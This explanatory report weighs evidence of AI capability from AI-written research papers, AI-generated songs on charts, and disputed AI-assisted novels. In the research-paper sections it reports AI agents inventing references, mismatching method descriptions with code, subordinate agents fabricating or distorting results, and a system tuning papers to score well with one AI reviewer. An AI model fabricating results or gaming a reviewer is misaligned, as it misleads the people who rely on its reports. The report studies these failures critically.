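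False acceptances matter more, however, when judging whether an AI-generated paper meets a conference's standard. At a conference that accepts 32% of submissions, as ICLR did in 2025, the conference would have accepted only about 43% of the papers that this automated reviewer passed. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a conference would have accepted the paper, though the tool can help a developer see whether one version of a system writes better papers than another.

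### Papers that pass an audit

The agents in the study by Zhang and colleagues worked cheaply and with little supervision, so their fabrications may reflect those conditions more than AI research in general. *ScientistTwo* describes a system that spends about $3,800 and two to three days on each paper and uses separate agents to check and correct the work. Its developers, mostly at Google, used Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They asked the system to improve on the published methods for 107 problems from papers accepted at three leading conferences, and it succeeded on 86.

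These papers outscored accepted human work under two AI reviewers. The system ran extra experiments and revised each draft in response to criticisms from one of them, ScholarPeer. The other, the Stanford reviewer, played no part in development, so it is the better test. It gave the system's papers 5.4 against 5.2 for accepted ICLR 2026 papers, and 5.6 against 5.5 for NeurIPS 2025. But it gave them 5.7 against 6.1 for papers selected as spotlights at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference.

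Leads of 0.1 and 0.2 mean little when the reviewer's scores for accepted and rejected papers differ by only 0.25. The revision process also shows how a system can learn to score well with a particular reviewer. Over two rounds, the average ScholarPeer score for 49 papers rose from 5.2 to 7.6, while the Stanford score rose only from 5.6 to 5.7. Some of the improvement was probably real, because the share of papers that the Stanford reviewer would accept rose from 49% to 69%.

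The Stanford reviewer's scores do reflect quality to some degree, though. It gave three papers by the AI Scientist an average of 2.5 and two by Zochi an average of 2.9, far below the 5.7 for ScientistTwo. A gap that large is unlikely to be noise, and it fits the other signs that systems have improved a great deal since 2025.

The audit is more informative than the scores. For 49 of the 86 papers, the developers reran the code, checked it for violations of the task's rules, looked up the references and compared the described method with the program. They reproduced the claimed results of all 49 and found no rule violations. None of the 1,814 references was invented, and every description matched its code. Without the agents dedicated to corrections, 19 of roughly 1,800 references were false and 11 of the 49 descriptions did not match the code.

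The developers ran this audit themselves and built the correcting agents to fix the kinds of fault it looks for, so an outside audit would be worth having. But whether a reference exists is a matter of fact, and correcting a nonexistent one is a real improvement even if the correction was designed with the audit in mind. The result suggests that developers can largely eliminate the kind of fabrication Zhang and colleagues found if they are willing to devote resources to checking.

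Rerunning code shows that the reported numbers are real, but not that the comparison was fair, that the improvement would hold on other data, or that the method was worth publishing. To assess those questions, the developers asked nine experienced human reviewers to rate 33 of the papers. The papers averaged 3.7 on a scale of 1 to 5 for overall readiness for a top venue. Compared directly with accepted human papers, they were rated on par overall, somewhat better on the choice of baselines and benchmarks, and slightly worse on the soundness of the method.

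This is better evidence than any of the AI scores, and it supports the claim that the system can produce papers of publishable quality. It doesn't show that the system can choose a worthwhile problem, because the system started from published problems.

The audit also doesn't check whether the central idea was new. ScientistTwo has an agent that scores ideas for novelty, but none of the four checks tests whether that agent is right. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to examine 50 research documents written by language models and look for existing work that the documents resembled. Earlier studies had asked experts how original such work seemed.

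The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed substantially from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi then checked these cases with the original papers' authors. The documents did not credit their sources, and plagiarism software was poor at catching them because they expressed the copied ideas in new words. People who look for resemblances will find more of them, and the models dated from 2024 or earlier. But a conference reviewer who doesn't know the source paper has little chance of noticing this sort of copying, and may even praise the idea as original.

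### Judges who know the question

Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions, then asked people who had written the papers to grade its work. They call this a shadow evaluation. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not look up the answers. The graders were very well informed, since they had spent months on the same question.

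One question was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables was built to handle. For each question, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power for experiments. On a scale of 1 to 6, the graders gave the personas paper a 2 ("reject") and the other paper a 1 ("strong reject").

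The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial ideas resembled the human authors' initial ideas. But they tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ideas within about ten hours, and wrote up the failures as negative findings. In the paper on detecting changed data, the agent tried a handful of signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed, an inference the grader called a huge leap.

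Both runs used less than half of the budget for model use. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. The Stanford reviewer was lenient here too. It recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented results in the final papers. Subordinate agents had invented or distorted results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. The papers failed because their experiments, though honestly reported, did not answer the research question. An audit of numbers and references would not have detected this problem.

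The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. A blind committee might have judged the content less harshly, but NeurIPS would probably have rejected both papers without review because they exceeded the page limit.

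*ScientistTwo* and the shadow evaluations seem to contradict each other, especially since both used Opus 4.8. Much of the difference probably lies in the task. ScientistTwo had an existing method to improve and a score for measuring success, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. The systems also differed. ScientistTwo was built to test many ideas and discard the weak ones, whereas Kirgis and colleagues used a general-purpose agent. Two papers are not enough to separate these explanations, but they show that good results on the first kind of task need not carry over to the second.

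As a check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex software. Most of the failures recurred, although this agent found a real dataset and used its whole model budget in just over two days. The team could not test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the two low scores do not establish a limit on what current systems can do.

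Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, from late October 2026, used some of those newer models. An agent based on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol chose its own questions about societal problems, carried out the research on a laptop and wrote it up. A second agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, reran each study from its records before the first agent revised the paper. Fujimura reports all five runs made after the design was frozen, though the decision to count the pilot among them came after three of the later results were known.

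The reviewing agent recomputed the results in every first draft. It mostly found problems in how the papers interpreted their results, which the research agent then corrected. Such errors can be easier to find with access to the records. Fujimura cites work by Luo and colleagues showing that leaked test data and selective reporting are far easier to detect from code and logs than from a finished paper. Other AI reviewers, who saw only the final papers, judged them to be at or near workshop level. The AI Scientist's successful paper met roughly the same standard in 2025, but here the developer discarded none of the five papers.

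## What does a chart position say about an AI-made song?

A chart position is a form of market acceptance, and its value as evidence depends on which listener actions the compilers count and how many it took to reach that position. In November 2025, an AI-generated country song reached number one on a very small Billboard chart in the United States, and news outlets in several countries reported it as a first.

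### Three thousand downloads

"Walk My Walk", an AI-made song credited to a fictional singer called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart dated 8 November and stayed there for a second week. The chart, one of many the trade magazine publishes, counts only paid downloads, which few people still buy. 99.5 QYK (2025), a country radio station, reported estimates of around 3,000 sales. Particle.news' *AI-Made 'Walk My Walk' Holds No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Sales* gives roughly 2,500 and credits the figure to Luminate, which supplies Billboard's data.

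Billboard's figures for other songs make both numbers believable. According to an August issue of Billboard's *Country Update* (2025), a remix by Morgan Wallen, one of the biggest stars in country music, reached number one on the same chart with 4,000 sales. Radio X reported that Walker Hayes sold 10,300 copies of "Fancy Like" in the week it reached number one in June 2021. By May 2026, a Miranda Lambert song entered at number 13 with only 1,000 sales, according to Billboard's *Country Update* (2026).

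Breaking Rust therefore sold almost as many downloads as a star, but most listeners no longer buy downloads. At $1.29 a song, 3,000 downloads cost less than $4,000. Chart compilers try to screen out bulk purchases, and nobody has shown that these sales were fake. But even if they were all genuine, a few thousand keen or curious buyers in a country of more than 300 million people were enough to put the song on the chart.

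The Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart, is much harder to enter. It covers all genres and combines streams, radio play and sales, so a few thousand downloads add little compared with the millions of streams a hit gets in a week. Its rankings still depend partly on Billboard's rules. In October 2025 Billboard changed its rules for removing old songs, and Teddy Swims's "Lose Control" dropped out after more than two years, according to Michigan Public's *After months of the same songs on the Hot 100, 'Billboard' tweaks* (2025).

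The streaming figures for "Walk My Walk" look far more impressive than its sales. By mid-November the song had over 3.6 million streams on Spotify, and Breaking Rust had 2.3 million monthly listeners there, according to CFJC Today's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart* (2025). The song had more than a thousand streams for every download in the week it reached number one, although the streams had built up since its release. A stream is also a weaker sign of approval than a purchase, because it costs a subscriber nothing extra and a playlist can play songs the listener didn't choose.

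"Walk My Walk" wasn't Breaking Rust's most streamed song. "Livin' on Borrowed Time" had more, passing 4 million streams, according to Particle.news. The Week's *The most downloaded country song in the US is AI-generated*, citing *Time*, reports that "Walk My Walk" was missing from Spotify's and Apple Music's daily country charts. Its audience was real, but small by the standards of country hits.

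Unlike chart compilers, radio programmers choose which songs to include, and they showed less interest. A second AI act, Cain Walker, held third, ninth and eleventh place on the sales chart in November. Neither act appears in the top 60 of the Country Airplay chart printed in the 5 December issue of Billboard's *Country Update* (2025), where the lowest song reached an audience of about 0.9 million and the highest 27.2 million. Programmers may have disliked the songs or objected to AI, or perhaps no record company was promoting the acts to them. A month is also a short time in country radio, where that week's number one song had taken 48 weeks to reach the top.

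### Who wrote and who sang

DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) describes Breaking Rust as entirely an AI creation, "from instrumentals to vocals to image". The credits name Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor as the songwriter. Moderelli (2025), in *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart*, could trace that name only to another project, Defbeatsai. So AI almost certainly made the recording, but a person may have written some of the words, and nobody outside the project knows how many versions that person threw away. Some selection is likely, since Billboard reports that Nashville songwriters who use Suno, a popular music generator, often run a song through it three times or more before they get a version they like.

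The division of labour is clearer for Xania Monet, who also entered the charts in autumn 2025. According to the company blog post *AI Artists Just Crashed the Billboard Charts*, Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a songwriter from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and uses Suno, with some help from other people, to turn them into songs. AI therefore supplies most of the music and the performance. One song topped R&B Digital Song Sales, a sales chart like Breaking Rust's. Monet also appeared on Hot R&B Songs and reached number three on Hot Gospel Songs. These charts combine streams, radio play and sales, so a few thousand buyers cannot raise a song's position as easily, although gospel is a small field.

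Hallwood Media also signed Monet to a multimillion-dollar deal after a bidding contest in which offers reached $3 million. A company that risks its own money has probably checked carefully whether the audience is real. But Hallwood was paying for Jones's lyrics and story as well as the sound of the recordings. The deal is therefore good evidence that a songwriter can build a career with Suno, but much weaker evidence that Suno could have produced the same success without Jones.

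By the summer of 2026, a song made with AI had entered the Hot 100. "Rubberz", by the rapper Fenix Flexin, was at number 58 when Harding's *Rapper Insists He 'Freestyled' Hit Song. Critics Claim It's AI Slop* reported that he denied AI had generated it. He later admitted using AI, according to Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026), which calls the song AI-generated. That is far more commercial success than 3,000 downloads. But Fenix Flexin already had fans, and a known name brings listeners that an anonymous upload would not get. It is also unclear how much of the song he made himself.

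In January 2026 the Swedish branch of IFPI, the recording industry's international body, barred "Jag vet, du är inte min" by the AI artist Jacub from the national chart, Sverigetopplistan, on the grounds that AI had mainly generated it. The team behind the song replied that human songwriters and producers had made it through a "human-driven creative process". Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), an opinion piece by Steve Canfield, points out that the team defended the writing but did not address the recording. If both sides were right, people wrote much of the song and AI performed it, which is close to Monet's case.

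### Can't tell, don't mind, or prefer it

When many people play an AI-made song, they may be unable to tell that AI made it, they may know and not mind, or they may prefer it to human music. These are very different achievements, but reports about AI music often fail to distinguish them.

The best-known figure comes from the streaming service Deezer, which commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025. Participants heard three tracks, two of them AI-generated, and had to decide which were fully AI-generated. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% failed and "couldn't tell the difference". The clips were all rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

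O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that anyone who got even one track wrong failed. Someone who guessed each track by coin toss would fail 87.5% of the time, so the scoring rule accounts for most of the 97% failure rate.

Only 3% of people got all three tracks right, fewer than the 12.5% expected from guessing. One likely reason is that people assume a song is human-made unless something sounds wrong, and that assumption fails when two of the three tracks are AI-generated. Some people may also have overthought their answers. When O'Brien tried the same clips on ten people, several found one song so obviously artificial that they suspected a trap and called it real. One of the ten got everything right, and together they judged 43% of the individual tracks correctly, about what guessing would give in so small a group.

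The Deezer test supports the claim that people can't tell which songs are AI-made, but only for the three clips it used. It doesn't show whether people mind AI-made music or what they prefer, because listeners were asked to identify the tracks, not rate them.

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) ran a better test of the same ability. It paired AI songs that users had shared on a Reddit forum for Suno with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates commercial AI music. The researchers had no hand in making the AI songs. The final sample was 308 listeners, who each judged four pairs. Listeners identified the AI song in 53% of randomly matched pairs, no better than chance. When the two songs were very similar, they identified it 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs also had lyrics.

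So people can hear a difference when the comparison is close, and many of them mentioned the voice when they explained their choice. But these percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't decide. None of these answers was correct, since every pair contained exactly one AI song. Including them, listeners identified the AI song in only about a third of cases. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music. The AI songs dated from February 2025 or earlier, and songs from newer generators are probably harder to identify.

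On average, people do mind when music is made with AI. In a second Deezer survey, 41% of people who stream music wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks, although 61% would listen to one at least once out of curiosity (Wendel, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, 2026). Luminate found that net interest in music made with AI fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). A negative figure means that more people feel uncomfortable with it than comfortable.

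An average like that is weak evidence about whether a song can chart. In a July 2026 Luminate study that Canfield cites, 38% of Americans were less interested in music made with generative AI, but 28% were more interested. A song can top a sales chart with purchases from a tiny fraction of that 28%.

The second Deezer survey also shows how hard it is to tell whether listeners don't mind AI music or don't know they have it. About 74% of people who stream music thought their playlists had no fully AI-generated tracks, while nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer that October had at least one in the libraries they brought with them. These are different groups, and a single track in a library of hundreds is enough to count. The gap suggests that many people have AI music without knowing it, but it can't show whether they would delete it if they knew.

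A few experiments do find a preference for AI music. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), participants chose between AI and human tracks meant to sound calm or upbeat, and 51.2% preferred the AI track while 43.1% preferred the human one. But 32 of the 34 people who preferred the calm AI track thought a person had composed it. The study suggests that they may have been choosing what they took to be human music. Their enjoyment could also have shaped their guess, since someone who dislikes AI and enjoys a track may conclude that a person made it. Either way, these 32 people did not knowingly prefer AI music. Participants also rated the human tracks as better at creating the intended mood, by 58.9% to 33.9%.

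Figueiredo and colleagues mention an earlier study, by Grötschla and colleagues, in which listeners generally preferred AI songs to the human songs they imitated. Grötschla's team had chosen the AI songs by hand, and the human songs came from independent artists, not from the charts. Even so, listeners can prefer a selected AI song to an ordinary song by a working musician, at least when they hear only the sound.

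The evidence doesn't show which of the three explanations is right for "Walk My Walk". Breaking Rust's profiles did not disclose the use of AI, so many of the first buyers may not have known. Once the story was in the news, some people probably bought the song because AI had made it. The sales do show that a few thousand people were willing to pay about a dollar for the song.

### Plays without listeners

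All of this assumes that real people are listening. Deezer runs software that detects AI-generated tracks, and its figures suggest that much of their apparent audience is fake.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of new tracks | Share of all streams | Fraudulent share of those streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | Not given | Not given |
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% | Up to 70% |
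| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | Not given | Up to 85% (for 2025) |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | Up to 85% (for 2025) |

The October figures come from *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). If the fraudulent share were still 85%, real people listening to fully AI-generated music would account for between 0.15% and 0.45% of Deezer's streams. That is tiny for music that makes up half of all new tracks, but the comparison is a little unfair because new human tracks also compete with decades of older music, and most of them get few plays too. Deezer also keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which must reduce their audience. Deezer licenses its detector to other companies, so it benefits when the industry worries about AI fraud.

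Fraudsters upload tracks, have automated accounts play them, and collect the royalties. AI makes this easier because the scheme needs many songs. In the best-known prosecution, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, in September 2024. According to the indictment, he had bots play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times, for more than $10 million in royalties. At one point he estimated that 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, or about 661,000 streams in total. Spread over so many songs, that is only a few plays a day for each, which helped keep any single song from attracting attention.

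This kind of fraud inflates the total for AI music but would not put a song in the charts. Somebody who wants a chart position has to concentrate the plays or purchases on one song instead, where the chart compilers are more likely to notice. So Deezer's 85% does not mean that 85% of Breaking Rust's streams were false, but claims about how many streams AI music gets as a whole are nearly useless until somebody has removed the fraud. Deezer withholds royalties for the fraudulent streams it detects.

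### Charts that exclude AI-generated songs

On 29 July 2026, eleven record companies, including Universal, Sony and Warner, proposed rules to keep AI-generated songs out of the charts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*. A recording developed with generative AI could chart only if it was "substantially human made" and free of any suspicion of chart manipulation. Its makers would also need to have used a lawful, authorised AI service, followed that service's terms, complied with copyright and related laws, and told listeners about the AI where the law or industry standards require it.

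IFPI backed the principles and began applying them the next day to the official charts it manages in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, according to Canfield.

The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA, 2026) followed on 25 August, making wholly AI-generated tracks ineligible starting with the chart dated 31 August. Songs that use AI in a supporting role can still enter. ARIA can remove a song from past and future charts and take back a number-one award, and artists can appeal with evidence of how they made the recording.

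Under these rules, a song's eligibility depends mainly on who performs it. ARIA uses the definitions from an industry labelling scheme of 10 July, which classes a track as AI-generated if AI produced the whole track, the lead vocal or a key instrumental part. RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* (2026) gives ARIA's own example, in which an AI lead vocal disqualifies a song but AI backing vocals behind a human singer may not. Xania Monet's songs would presumably be disqualified, even though Jones writes the words.

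The labelling scheme does not cover lyrics or composition, so a song written entirely by AI could probably qualify if people sang and played it. Canfield sees a practical reason for this limit. Software can find traces of AI in a recording, but no test can show who thought of a melody or a verse. A chart compiled this way could therefore contain a good deal of uncounted AI songwriting.

The companies had reasons for these rules unrelated to the songs' quality. Universal and Sony are suing Suno for copyright infringement, and ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, argued that rewarding unlicensed AI output would undercut the recorded music that ARIA exists to represent. She also said that the charts would remain a transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes, but a wholly AI-generated song could now be the most-played track in the country and not appear on them.

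An AI-generated song's absence from a chart that bars such songs is not evidence that it failed, and the same holds for any venue that bars AI work. After August 2026, the Australian chart cannot measure the success of AI-generated songs at all. Measuring their success in Australia will require the unfiltered streaming and sales data, before ARIA applies its rules.

Billboard has chosen to label AI-generated songs instead. Stereogum reports that these songs can still enter Billboard's charts, and that Luminate planned to start marking them in its data before the end of 2026. Billboard already uses Deezer's detector to identify them. If the labels are accurate, American charts will become better evidence than they were in 2025, because they will show how many AI-generated songs get in, how high they climb and how long they stay, including songs whose makers never mentioned AI.

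## What does a book contract or a prize say about AI writing?

A publishing contract ought to be better evidence than a few thousand downloads, because an editor has read the manuscript and the publisher risks an advance on it. But in the best-known cases, nobody has established how much of the book AI wrote, and the authors deny using AI to write it.

### Shy Girl

In February 2025, Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that drew thousands of ratings on the book review site Goodreads. Hachette, one of the largest publishers in the English-speaking world, released a British edition that November and planned an American one for the following spring. Readers had been complaining for months that the prose seemed AI-generated. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one on 19 March 2026, a day after the New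 York Times showed it evidence of AI use.

By then the British edition had sold 1,800 print copies. More than 4,900 Goodreads ratings averaged 3.51 out of 5, according to The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*. That is a fairly low score for the site, though some readers may have marked the book down because they suspected AI. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly (2026) had called the novel "lackluster" in its review.

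Ballard told the New York Times that she did not use AI, but that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version used it without her knowledge. She said she couldn't explain further because she was planning legal action. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports a detector's estimate that AI generated 78% of the text.

The dispute is over how much AI contributed and who was responsible, since Ballard does not deny that it contributed something. If the 78% figure is about right, a mostly AI-written novel satisfied a major publisher and found a modest readership. If AI only reworked a draft that Ballard had written, the plot, the characters and much of the appeal were hers, and the case provides little evidence about whether AI can write a novel.

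### What an editor is buying

An editor deciding whether to acquire a book considers its likely sales, whether it fits the publisher's list, and whether the author will help promote it. Good prose helps, but a publisher can reasonably turn down a well-written book with no obvious readership or buy a clumsily written one that people are already talking about.

*Shy Girl* probably belongs to the second kind. Thad McIlroy, an industry consultant quoted by Publishers Weekly, says that publishers buy self-published books mainly because of the online chatter and the sales that come with it. If that was Hachette's reason, it was largely betting that the book would keep attracting readers, and its contract was not an independent judgment of the writing.

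Editors also have no routine way of knowing who wrote the sentences. Hachette requires original work and asks authors to disclose any use of AI. Penguin Random House's contracts require originality too, and the company has trained its editors to discuss AI with authors. Both publishers rely heavily on authors to be honest and to know what any editor they hired did.

Most publishers also trust non-fiction authors to check their own facts, and authors promise in the contract that the book is accurate. Steven Rosenbaum's 2026 non-fiction book reached readers with invented quotations, although quotations are among the easiest things to check, since somebody can look up the source or ask the person quoted. Experienced readers can approve a text without making such checks, as happened with the invented references in conference papers. A contract for a non-fiction book is therefore evidence that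 the argument interested an editor, but hardly any evidence that the contents are true.

Cancellations are no better as a measure of quality. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) points out that AI-generated work does not qualify for copyright in the United States, so a publisher could in theory pay millions for a text anyone may copy. Rachel Noorda, a book industry researcher, thinks publishers' limits on AI tend to reflect the market more than ethics. Concerns about either copyright or the market would lead a publisher to drop even an excellent book.

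### The contract worth over $2 million

In July 2026 Minotaur, part of Macmillan, won a 14-way auction for *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a first crime novel by Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry. Reports of the price for this and a second book range from $2 million to $4 million. On 29 July, while other rights were still being sold, Falade's agents withdrew the manuscript.

The reports differ on who ended the deal and on the author's name. The OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives the name as Valade and says that Minotaur cancelled the contract after AI detectors raised suspicions. Other reports spell the name Falade, and those that quote the agents' email to publishers show that the agents acted first. The agents wrote that they could no longer authenticate how the manuscript had developed,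 but they did not say that AI had written it.

The agents say they asked Falade about AI before the auction and accepted his assurances, but that parts of his account changed when an editor's questions led them to ask again. Falade says nobody had asked him. He denies using AI to write the book, though he told the Wall Street Journal that he used it for research. He believes his race contributed to the scrutiny. He has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages about the book's development, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026).

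The agents gave up a commission of at least $300,000, which Plagiarism Today finds telling. This suggests their doubts were serious. But an agent who sells a book on a false assurance risks losing the trust of every publisher, so withdrawing could make sense even if the agents thought Falade had probably written it.

An auction like this would be impressive evidence if AI had written the book, because the bidders were professionals and a first novel has no sales record to guide them. They were not 14 independent judges, though, since knowing that rivals want a manuscript makes it more attractive. But the same events could easily have happened if no AI system could write such a novel. Some human authors will be wrongly suspected of using AI, and some of them will fail to convince their agents that they didn't. The case should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of what AI can do.

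The book's withdrawal is just as weak as evidence that AI writes badly. People of Color in Tech's *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the agents withdrew the book because of doubts about its history and called it "an incredible manuscript" in the same email. Counting the withdrawal as a failure for AI would mean assuming that AI wrote the book and ignoring what the bidders thought of it.

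That autumn, the Quebec publisher Boréal cut ties with Thélyson Orélien, author of the prize-winning novel *C'était ça ou mourir*, after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files. Boréal could not establish how he had used AI and thought there might never be a definite answer (Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026)). Orélien denies using AI in the novel (Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026)). In November, an agent withdrew Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's romance *Wild Horse Country* after a British publisher's detector flagged it. Mertens says she wrote it herself and has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it (The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026)).

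Four books that might be by AI are not equivalent to one or two that certainly are, because whatever leads people to mistake human writing for AI writing could have caused the suspicion in all four cases.

### Prizes

Prize juries come closer than editors to judging the writing itself, since they don't have to sell the book. Five of the 7,806 entries to the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize won regional prizes. If AI had written one of those five, it would have passed a far more selective review than those of the conferences discussed so far.

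Soon after the literary magazine Granta published the winning stories in May, critics claimed that phrases in Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove" were typical of ChatGPT. A detector flagged two other winning stories, one as fully and one as partly AI-generated. Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said that "perhaps we never will know". The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, then examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. It announced in its *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that it was satisfied the winners had not used AI to write their stories. Nazir later won the overall prize.

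Drafts can be faked, but the foundation saw evidence that online critics had not. Unless new evidence emerges, the prize should count as a success for human writers.

Rie Kudan, by contrast, volunteered that she had used AI. In January 2024, when she won the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's best-known award for new fiction writers, she said that about 5% of her novel, published in English as *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, was taken directly from ChatGPT. She later explained that the figure was approximate and that the passages were a chatbot's replies to one of the characters. The novel is therefore only lightly AI-assisted. The jury's decision shows that ChatGPT could write convincing lines for a chatbot character, but there was already little reason to doubt this.

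### Novels that AI did write, or probably did

The clearest cases in which writers admit using AI are in self-publishing, where no editor has to accept the book. A romance novelist who goes by Coral Hart says she has produced 370 novels with AI since 2025, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). In one year she reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names and sold roughly 50,000 copies. Those sales are enough for a real business, but they average at most about 250 copies a book.

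Hart's sales may not be typical. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon and matched them to daily sales. None of the books included a disclosure about AI text. The team counted a book as having "substantial" AI text if the detector attributed more than 25% of it to AI, so this group could range from human drafts heavily edited with AI to novels written entirely by AI.

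Books with substantial AI text made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of copies sold up to 90 days after release. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of the sample and 71.7% of sales. On average, a book with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as one with none detected. It was also less than half as likely to reach the top 5% by early sales.

Some books with substantial AI text sold far better than the average. The highest-earning one brought in $643,000 on 80,431 sales, more than 40 times the British print sales of *Shy Girl*. These books' share of all sales also rose, from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, partly because there were more of them.

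The authorship of any single title is uncertain, because detectors sometimes miss AI text and sometimes flag human text. But false alarms are a much less plausible explanation for a pattern across thousands of books than for one flagged manuscript. The study is good evidence that novels containing a lot of AI text can sell in commercial quantities. It can't show how good the writing is, because covers, prices, advertising and Amazon's recommendations also affect sales, and most buyers presumably didn't know the books contained AI text.

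### Reading without knowing

A blind reading experiment removes most of these uncertainties. The researchers know who or what wrote each passage, readers see only the text, and the results include every comparison, even those that the AI loses.

The most thorough study is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), by three of the same researchers, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had the same task of writing up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Each received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of what should happen.

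Readers then saw a human and an AI passage side by side, in random order and without labels, and chose the better-written one. In separate comparisons, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the original passages that the writers had been asked to imitate. Each model produced one passage, which the researchers compared with three human attempts at the same task.

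| Readers | Prompted AI chosen for quality | Prompted AI chosen for style | Fine-tuned AI chosen for quality | Fine-tuned AI chosen for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |

The percentages for fine-tuned AI are the researchers' own estimates. For prompted AI, they published odds ratios, which make the preferences look more extreme than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two passages to choose from, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so if readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is (p/(1−p))². The experts' ratio of 0.13 for quality therefore means they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. The researchers describe this as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing, but the experts picked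 the human passage just under three times as often as the AI one.

With prompting alone, experts clearly preferred the human writers, while the public slightly preferred the AI. An editor deciding whether a manuscript will sell might care more about the public's preference. After fine-tuning, experts also preferred the AI, though their preference on quality was modest. That quality result is based on 270 judgements of 30 AI passages, with a confidence interval of about 52% to 63%.

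General readers agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, so their 70% does not mean they agreed about particular passages. The experts agreed with one another much more. They originally objected partly to clichés, which fine-tuning reduced.

The comparison put the human writers at a disadvantage in some ways. They imitated a celebrated author's voice after reading 20 samples, whereas each fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published. They might have done better in their own style, and they were not the celebrated authors. Every passage was also written from an outline that already set out its events. The experiment shows that a 2024 model, given such an outline, could write a page of literary prose that expert readers liked at least as well as the work of promising human writers.

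This claim is narrower than the one a book contract seems to support, but the evidence for it is far better. The authorship is certain, both sides had the same brief, and the readers could not be influenced by an author's following or a rival's bid. Each fine-tuned model supplied just one passage, so no one could have generated a thousand and shown only the best. The experiment can't test whether a model can sustain a plot and characters for 300 pages. A contract for a novel known to be written by AI would help to answer that, but the famous contracts are all disputed.

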